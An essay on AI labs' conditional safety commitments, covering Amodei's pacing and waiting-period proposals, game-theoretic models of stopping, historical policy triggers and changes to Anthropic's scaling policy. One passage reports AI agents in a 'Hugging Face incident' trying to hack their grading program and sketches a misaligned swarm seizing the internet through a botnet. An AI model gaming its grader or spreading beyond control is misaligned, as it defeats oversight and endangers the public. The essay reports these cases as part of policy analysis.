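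The policy's sixfold safety margin makes the amount of warning less predictable than this. A model that passes a test is at least sixfold below the dangerous threshold in effective compute. Effective compute has grown fourfold by the next test, so when the company gets its first warning, the new model could be anywhere from 1.5-fold (6 ÷ 4) to almost sixfold below the threshold.

| Growth in effective compute | Time between tests | Shortest warning | Longest warning |
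|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 7.2 months | 2.1 months | 9.3 months |
| Hundredfold a year | 3.6 months | 1.1 months | 4.7 months |

Six months might therefore be too long even with tenfold growth, and it is always too long with hundredfold growth. Testing more often would bring the warning closer to 4.7 months, the longest figure, but that is still not enough. The company would have to start on the safeguards before any warning or stop every time it approached a new threshold. Frequent stops would make the promise more expensive to keep.

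### Amodei's case for slowing down

Another option is to slow progress so that safeguards have time to catch up. In June 2026, Anthropic asked AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. According to The Decoder, Amodei wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, and he compared this to the inspections aircraft must pass.

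By 12 September, Amodei (2026) thought an early form of recursive self-improvement had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produced.

His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had also sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had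 been its own.

Amodei does not use "pacing" to mean halting training or technical progress. He means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. His plan had three steps:

- Companies give embedded evaluators employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
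- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the one step that it could take alone.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous behavior. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

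In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

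### Five principles for legislation

Amodei's next essay partly answers that criticism by asking for laws. Published on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation for frontier developers based on five principles:

- Risk assessment: companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. They would also disclose serious incidents.
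- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit: a company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
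- Pacing the frontier: an agency would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The pacing principle is a conditional commitment written into law. In September, Amodei also suggested limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. Parekh explains that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh thinks the pacing principle and the government's power to block training would together come close to a license to train.

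Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. A good process would make the decisions fairer, but it would still involve the contested judgment calls that worry Lifland, most of which the speed limit avoids.

### The waiting period

Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. He calls the wait a control rod, after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

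The wait doesn't require a finding of danger, so a company gains nothing by disputing test results and doesn't have to admit that anything is wrong. The wait also gives evaluators time to look for problems.

Someone still has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, and a developer might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. annawang's proposal addresses this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so the small steps add up. A developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty.

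It is harder to separate one kind of research from another. If a safety team uses the new model to fix a bug in the training software, the next training run may also go faster. The rule also delays harmless models, because it does not distinguish them from dangerous ones.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a shorter version of this rule. Safety and security staff can still use the new model during it. Parekh notes that Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

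Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The delay helped the company move more staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff had already left the main capability teams for safety and security work, and over 100 more were moving.

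Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. This condition for ending the delay is vague, since only Anthropic can say whether it is satisfied. Anthropic also chose when to delay, so its decision is only weak evidence that the company would stop if a trigger required it to at a worse time.

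### How much time these measures buy

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 3 times as fast. During the wait, the researchers do the equivalent of 150 days of unassisted work instead of 180. The missing work takes 10 days with the new model, so they end up 10 days behind. If the new model made research twice as fast as the old one does, they would end up 30 days behind.

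These delays accumulate from one model to the next. Lifland estimated the total effect, and so did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
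|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in the models, which Lifland considers generous. Lifland considers the 14-day wait non-negligible and useful as practice, but thinks even 60 to 90 days would slow AI much less than necessary.

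Gould and Bostock compare their result with the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for. In their figures, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. Each day of waiting delays it by 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days and by 2.1 days when it is 60. If this ratio keeps falling, gaining a full year would take a wait of about six months or more.

The six-week delay to pretraining does even less to slow AI. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic didn't stop its other research, though the figure may be slightly higher. It also happens only once, while the 14-day wait would apply to model after model. The six-week delay was mainly meant to give Anthropic time for safety and security work, so the 18,000 fixes may matter more than the few days.

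Häggström found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. To be generous, he assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations of models before losing the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress would happen during the waits, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 extra days. If research continued during the waits and each model were twice as useful as the one before, the calculation above would give 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's 37.

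He also objected that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt it without guarantees that competitors will do the same. The Straits Times saw the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands for new models.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the strategy behind Anthropic's voluntary steps. Amodei hopes to create a "race to the top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because job candidates ask for them. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens and usually does some good. But he says Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and he considers its idea of the top "woefully inadequate".

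A fourteen-day wait is easier to defend as a trial. Anthropic can find out how much the wait slows its researchers, whether staff follow the rule, and what testers discover in that time. But a trial should lead to a decision, and saying the wait may grow doesn't commit the company to lengthening it.

### Why Amodei rejects a general pause

Amodei still thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

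His concern about authoritarian states is a better argument against a long pause by the United States alone than against a slowdown. He thinks the US has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Parrack (2026) goes further in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that pacing may slow the country little or not at all overall. But the US would lose any lead during an indefinite halt that China didn't join, and even Lifland's plan allows development to resume in that case.

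AI's benefits are a serious reason to avoid delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a short pause would mean that some people die who could have been cured. But a catastrophe could kill far more people and might keep people from ever getting the cures, so the case for a pause depends on how likely it is to prevent a catastrophe.

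The main disagreement is therefore about whether companies can make AI safe in the time they have. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". He is promising the most severe response, but as stated, the trigger depends entirely on what the company believes.

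## Why a promise to stop later is hard to believe, and what can make it binding

An AI company gives up little when it promises to stop if its models become dangerous, but keeping that promise could be extremely expensive. By the time a model meets the condition for stopping, the company has paid to build it, customers want it, and rivals may be only a few months behind. The ability that makes the model dangerous may also make it valuable. For example, an AI system that can replace a research team would be very useful to a frontier developer. Stopping is therefore most expensive when the promise requires it, and anyone who foresees this has reason to doubt the promise.

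Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best for its maker when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can face this problem even if it knows exactly what its policies will do and never changes its goals. In one of the paper's examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so its best plan is to refuse to pay for dams and levees there. If people believed it would refuse, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there and the government then builds the dams and levees.

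The government in this example can change its mind without being shortsighted, because its refusal was useful for influencing where people built, and by the time the levees are needed, people have already built. Patents pose the same problem. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage them to invent things, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. Few people would let officials decide afterwards whether to honor each patent. Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to choose other policies the same way, by comparing how well different rules work and then sticking to one.

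Suppose an AI company's promise to stop brings it benefits worth 2, such as easier hiring and more patient regulators. Suppose also that there is a 20 percent chance that a model will cross the trigger, in which case the company would lose 5 by stopping. The expected loss is 1, which is less than the benefits, so the company is right to make the promise. But if a model does cross the trigger, the company already has its 2 and can avoid losing 5 by continuing. If everyone foresees this, nobody gives the company the benefits, so it would be better off if it could bind itself to stop.

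The flood plain example has another parallel in AI. If investors and customers expect a company to keep developing AI, they will build data centers and businesses around its next model. The more they build, the more a halt would cost, and the less likely the company is to halt.

Two decades before Kydland and Prescott, Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) asked how anyone can make such a promise believable. His answer was to change your own incentives, visibly and irreversibly, so that keeping the promise is in your interest. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

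### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers have each promised to stop at an agreed threshold, and both have just crossed it. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 3. If both continue, each gets 1, because they share the risk of a catastrophe. A developer that stops alone gets 0, since it loses the race and still faces the danger from its rival's model. The result depends on the payoff a developer gets for continuing when the other stops.

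| One developer's choice | Payoff if its rival stops | Payoff if its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, if continuing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Continue, if continuing alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two developers each get 3 if both stop and 1 if both continue, while a developer that continues alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Each developer gains 1 by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue even though both would be better off if they stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty for continuing can solve it, but only if the chance of detection times the size of the penalty exceeds 1. The penalty therefore has to be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and above 10 if they catch one in ten.

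If continuing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the developer is more worried about a catastrophe, its best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Let p be the chance that the rival stops. Stopping is then worth 3p on average, and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Stopping is better if p is above 50 percent. This is a problem of trust, because neither developer wants to cheat but each fears being the only one to stop.

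Verification helps in both games. If continuing alone pays 4, verification makes it possible to penalize a developer that continues. If continuing alone pays 2, verification gives each developer evidence that the other has stopped, which may be enough without any penalty. It also reduces the loss to a developer that stops while its rival continues. If that developer can find out early and resume work, getting 0.5 instead of 0, it needs to be only about 33 percent confident that its rival will stop.

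A shared public announcement that both developers will stop helps only if the payoff from continuing alone is 2. Each then has a reason to keep its word as long as it expects the other to do the same. The announcement doesn't prove that either will stop, since a developer that secretly planned to continue would also want its rival to stop. If the payoff is 4, a developer has just as much reason to continue as before, even if it fully believes its rival's announcement.

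Trust becomes harder with more developers. Suppose a developer does well only if all its rivals stop, and each rival is independently 90 percent likely to stop. The chance that they all stop is 59 percent with five rivals but only 48 percent with seven.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, studied when each kind of game arises between two countries. In their model, racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries none. If the countries think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the value of winning, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when they are almost level. If they think the harm would be greater, they face a problem of trust, and if they think it would be great enough, each pauses whatever the other does. When one country is well ahead, it may also pause while the laggard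 races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

That last result is a warning to a leading company that promises to stop alone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports it. In that experiment, mutual restraint isn't always in the players' interest. Two players who always develop safely get 59 each, while two who never do get 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so restraint is better for them only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 percent.

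Real developers can also react to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed whenever they like, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The result depends on how four quantities compare:

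- α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capabilities
- β, the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's capabilities grow
- g, the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed
- λ, the disaster rate that racing would bring, averaged in a particular way

If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is stable and constant racing is not. Between these boundaries, either can be stable, so the firms' expectations of each other matter. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because a firm that waits for it gives up less growth.

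This is encouraging for conditional commitments. Firms with no reason to slow down today may have one later, when the risk is higher, and they can work out the terms in advance. But the model assumes that both firms know how high the risk is. A firm that underestimates it may keep racing.

In the middle range, the firms can enforce their agreement by threatening to race forever if either one breaks it. Carrying out the threat would endanger both firms, but it is credible in the model because neither gains by slowing down alone once its rival is racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.340 if it slows down for a while and 0.345 if it races from the start.

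The threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. Suppose safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and rivals find out about a new model six months late. A firm that cheats can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by revealing progress before release. This would require rivals to learn something about each other's unreleased models, but Anthropic removed much of that kind of evidence from METR's assessment.

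### Ways to bind a company

A company can bind itself most easily by staking its reputation on the promise. Schelling points out that this works only if people can see both the promise and the outcome. Companies publish their safety frameworks, but not most of the evidence about whether a model has crossed a trigger threshold. Reputation also matters less to a company that expects its next model to decide the race, because it doesn't expect to need anyone's trust afterwards.

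A company can also protect its reputation by finding an excuse for breaking its promise. Schelling says that someone who retreats from a commitment needs a persuasive way to reinterpret it, and a vague trigger makes one easy to find. But exact numbers can be hard to commit to. In a wage negotiation, it is hard to convince anyone that you will never move from an odd figure like $2.07, because $2.02 would be just as reasonable. A principle is easier to defend than an exact number. If developers set a log-perplexity limit of 0.72, a company whose next model would score 0.71 will ask what difference 0.01 makes. It would have more trouble explaining why it should train a model that nobody can monitor.

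Another way to make the promise binding is to give the decision to people with different incentives, such as a board or a group of trustees. Schelling gives the example of an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. A board with no financial stake might halt a project that the chief executive wants to continue, but it needs staff and investors to cooperate. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. Almost all employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A board that tried to enforce a capability threshold could face the same revolt, although this dispute wasn't about one.

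A company can also promise to stop only if its rivals do. This removes the risk of stopping alone, which makes the promise much easier to keep if continuing alone is worth 2. If it is worth 4, each company has an incentive to claim that the others aren't complying and use that as an excuse to continue. Even an honest company may not be able to tell whether its rivals have stopped. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that rivals don't need trust if they agree in advance on early warning signs and make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is rational. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, was writing about countries, but companies have the same problem.

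A contract can make a promise expensive to break. An AI company could copy the house buyer's bet by depositing $10 billion with a third party and forfeiting it if it trained past the trigger. But Schelling pointed out that the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. An AI company could likewise offer whoever would receive the deposit a share of its gains from continuing. This would be harder if the money were due to thousands of people, since the company would have to make a deal with all of them.

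OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract with a trigger based on AI capabilities, and its history shows how easily the parties can undo such a trigger. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft would have lost its rights just as they became most valuable. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as OpenAI systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

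In one respect, the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was better designed than most safety frameworks, because OpenAI could no longer decide alone that the trigger had been met. The clause lasted six months after that change. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and process were unchanged. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that made its payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that Microsoft kept its license until 2032 but lost exclusivity, and that the AGI clause was gone. The clause protected business interests, not the public, so the companies had every right to drop it. But two companies could just as easily drop a safety promise from a contract between them if both wanted to.

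A law is harder to escape because the company can't repeal it. It also binds rivals in the same country, so a company that obeys is less likely to be stopping alone. Fines have to exceed what a company gains by continuing, which may be a great deal. Lawmakers and regulators can also change their minds when the time comes, as the government does in the flood plain example. This may be especially likely if the company employs many people, or if they think only that company keeps the country ahead of a foreign rival. A partial remedy is to require a delay before any change to the law takes effect, so that nobody can weaken it in the week it applies.

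The most reliable way to make the promise binding, if anyone can build it, is a mechanism that enforces it without a new decision. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the manager from threats because the manager can't open it early. For AI, the equivalent might be chips that stop working unless an outside body regularly renews their license. If nobody could agree on whether a model was safe, the license would lapse and training would stop.

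Someone still has to decide what triggers the lock, and a company that supplies the test results can influence those results. The owner of the chips may also find a way around the lock. A lock that nobody can override would be disastrous if a false alarm shut down a hospital's computers, but the company can pressure anyone who is given an override.

### Bank capital rules in the United States

Governments have agreed on triggers in advance in other fields, and some of those triggers have been met. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank regulation as one example of a promise that is hard to believe. A regulator wants banks to believe it will shut down a weak bank. But when a bank gets into trouble, the regulator is tempted to give it more time and hope it recovers.

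American regulators often held back from forceful action against troubled banks in the 1980s. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, examined 72 banks that were having trouble meeting minimum capital standards. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. In 37 cases, GAO thought the regulators could and should have acted more forcefully. It recommended a "tripwire system" that would require them to do so.

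Congress passed one later that year. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) explains how it works. Regulators must place every bank in one of five categories according to its capital. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and it faces tighter restrictions if its capital keeps falling. When tangible equity, the most solid kind of capital, falls to 2 percent of assets or less, regulators generally have to close the bank within 90 days. They can make an exception only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, both agree and document why another course would be better.

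The first severe test of the rules was the financial crisis that began in 2007. Inspectors general from three federal agencies reviewed a sample of the 489 banks that became undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010. In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), they found that regulators had generally applied the rules as required and closed the weakest banks promptly. The rules also limited regulators' freedom to be lenient and helped stop desperate banks from gambling to recover their losses.

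The triggers worked as designed, but they came too late to do much good. About 60 percent of the undercapitalized banks failed. GAO counted 270 failures by September 2010 among banks that had gone through the process, and every one caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for banks that failed without going through the process. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the difference was still too small to distinguish from chance. The Richmond Fed found that the FDIC's losses were much larger in 2007–13 than in 1986–92, before the rules took full effect, and suggested that the accounting triggers might be part of the reason.

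Capital is a late signal because a bank can make bad loans for years before it has to record the losses. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. Regulators were free to act during that time but did so inconsistently. The 1991 law had also given them a separate, optional power to deal with bad management and poor loans before capital fell. Regulators applied the mandatory trigger consistently in the same crisis, but the inspectors general found that only one agency used the optional power to any extent, with 21 institutions. The others preferred tools they considered more flexible and just as effective.

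### Deficits, chemical weapons and sanctions

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact had a trigger as precise as the one in the bank rules. It required countries to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and Germany had been the pact's main advocate in the 1990s. By 2003, Germany and France were both over the limit, and the European Commission recommended moving them a step closer to sanctions. On 25 November that year, the EU's finance ministers refused and put the proceedings on hold. Germany and France couldn't vote on their own cases, but they could vote on each other's.

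The Commission went to court, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' decision to suspend the proceedings, but it didn't force them to adopt the Commission's recommendations. The ministers agreed on looser rules in 2005. In 2011, after the eurozone debt crisis, the EU changed the voting rule so that a fine the Commission recommended for a eurozone country would take effect unless a large majority of ministers rejected it. In 2016, Spain and Portugal became liable for fines, and the Commission itself recommended setting them at zero.

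The American red line on Syria was much less precise. On 20 August 2012, President Obama said that his "calculus" would change if the Syrian government began moving or using "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. He didn't say how many that was or what he would do. A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, according to the US government. Obama prepared to bomb Syria, but Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August he decided to ask for approval from Congress, which never held a final vote.

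Obama didn't carry out his threat against Syria, and it didn't prevent the sarin attack, but it probably helped remove most of Syria's chemical weapons. Whether the red line failed therefore depends on what it was for. In September 2013, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and about 1,300 tonnes had left the country by June 2014. However, Syria had kept some of its capacity, and its forces used sarin again in April 2017.

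The process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran came closest to a mechanism that takes effect without a new decision. A 2015 agreement lifted the sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Any country in the agreement could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, which then had 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions lifted. If the Council didn't, the sanctions returned. Russia and China couldn't protect Iran with a veto, because a veto could only stop the Council from keeping the sanctions lifted.

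France, Germany and the United Kingdom reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four of the 15 votes, and the sanctions returned about a week later. But Iran had been breaking the nuclear agreement's limits since 2019, and the three countries acted only when their right to do so was about to expire in October. The United States had tried to bring the sanctions back in 2020, but most of the Council thought it had lost the right by leaving the agreement. Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions, which made them easier for Iran to evade.

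### Why some triggers held

| Trigger | What happened if nobody made a decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US bank capital | The deadline for closing the bank kept running | Regulators complied, but too late to prevent large losses |
| EU deficits, 2003 | No sanctions | Ministers suspended the proceedings |
| Syrian chemical weapons, 2013 | No attack | No attack, but Syria gave up most of its weapons |
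| UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | Sanctions returned after 30 days | Sanctions returned, years after the first violations |

The triggers held where the response would happen unless someone acted to prevent it, and failed where the people in charge had to start it, because they found reasons not to. Precision doesn't explain the difference, since the EU's limit failed even though it was an exact number and nobody seriously disputed that Germany and France had exceeded it.

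Reversing the default helps only after someone starts the process. Bank regulators had to start it when a bank's figures crossed a set threshold. The three European countries could choose when to report Iran, and they waited for years. The EU adopted a reversed vote in 2011, but that made no difference to Spain and Portugal because the Commission didn't want to fine them. An AI commitment would therefore need both a test that automatically starts the process and a halt that continues until someone outside the company lifts it.

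It also matters who decides whether a limit has been crossed. Bank regulators don't own the banks they close. The EU's finance ministers were judging their peers and knew that they might be judged next. Under current safety frameworks, AI companies have a worse conflict of interest than the ministers did, because each company judges itself.

Four cases can't prove much, and they differ from AI in ways that mostly make the AI problem harder. A bank that crosses the last trigger is nearly worthless, so it has little power to resist. Iran was also weaker in September 2025 than it had been for years, after Israeli and American air strikes in June. But a frontier developer that crosses a trigger is probably at the height of its power, with the most capable model it has ever built. The best comparison is with Germany and France, the eurozone's two largest economies, which escaped penalties.

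Measuring how close a model is to automating AI research is also harder than measuring a bank's capital, because there are no comparable agreed rules for doing it. Even the accounting rules for bank capital gave a misleading picture in the financial crisis.

Stopping one AI developer could put a less careful one in the lead, which gives an AI regulator an argument for leniency. A bank regulator doesn't have this argument, because closing one bank doesn't make the others more dangerous.

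A failure of the bank rules was also recoverable. The insurance fund ran out of money in 2009, but depositors still got their insured savings back, and Congress could strengthen the rules afterwards. A trigger for catastrophic AI risk may have to work the first time, which is a good reason to test it earlier with less severe responses.

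## Whether AI companies have kept their conditional commitments

AI companies have mostly followed the safety rules they had in force, but they have rewritten some of those rules shortly before they would have become burdensome to follow. Anthropic has the longest record, with nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI has come closest to stopping work in response to a model reaching a published threshold, but it stopped only part of its work.

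### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy used AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. The company had to have a level's safeguards ready before it trained or released models that needed them. The promise to pause followed from this requirement. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the levels "implicitly" required a pause.

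Much of Anthropic's 2023 commitment was a promise to write further commitments later. The company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the later ones largely blank, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year and reported four lapses:

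- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
- The tests in one field weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic itself disclosed these small breaches of rules in force, and judged that they posed minimal risk. But the new version of its policy, published at the same time, relaxed two of the rules. Anthropic extended the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one had forced its teams to rush. It also dropped the fixed sixfold margin because nobody could predict precisely how large the margin needed to be. Both reasons are sensible, but the margin and the frequent tests gave the company time to prepare.

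Anthropic also widened its escape clause. In 2023, it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund point out that the 2024 version covered a much more ordinary situation. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

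### What changed in version 3.0

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It moved its more demanding safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

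Anthropic kept the level 3 safeguards it had activated in May 2025, and it promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals did. It also kept the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, its channel for anonymous complaints, and its yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

Anthropic added regular Risk Reports, which explain why the company is going ahead despite the risks and cover internal models if those pose significant extra risks. It also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

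The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
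- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until it at least matches them.

Neither rule applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Bank regulators closed failing banks on time largely because the deadline kept running unless someone intervened, whereas Anthropic's stricter safeguards now apply only if there is evidence that the conditions for them are met.

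Anthropic also changed its two thresholds for AI research. The lower one was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and crossing it obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from a model with goals of its own. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress. Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and defined the higher one as compressing two years of progress into one. By July, Anthropic had added an alternative test, which was whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

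Anthropic also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks and dropped its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never given a formal threshold. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer thought these risks likely to be catastrophic. Less than six months later, OpenAI paused because of a cyber threshold.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

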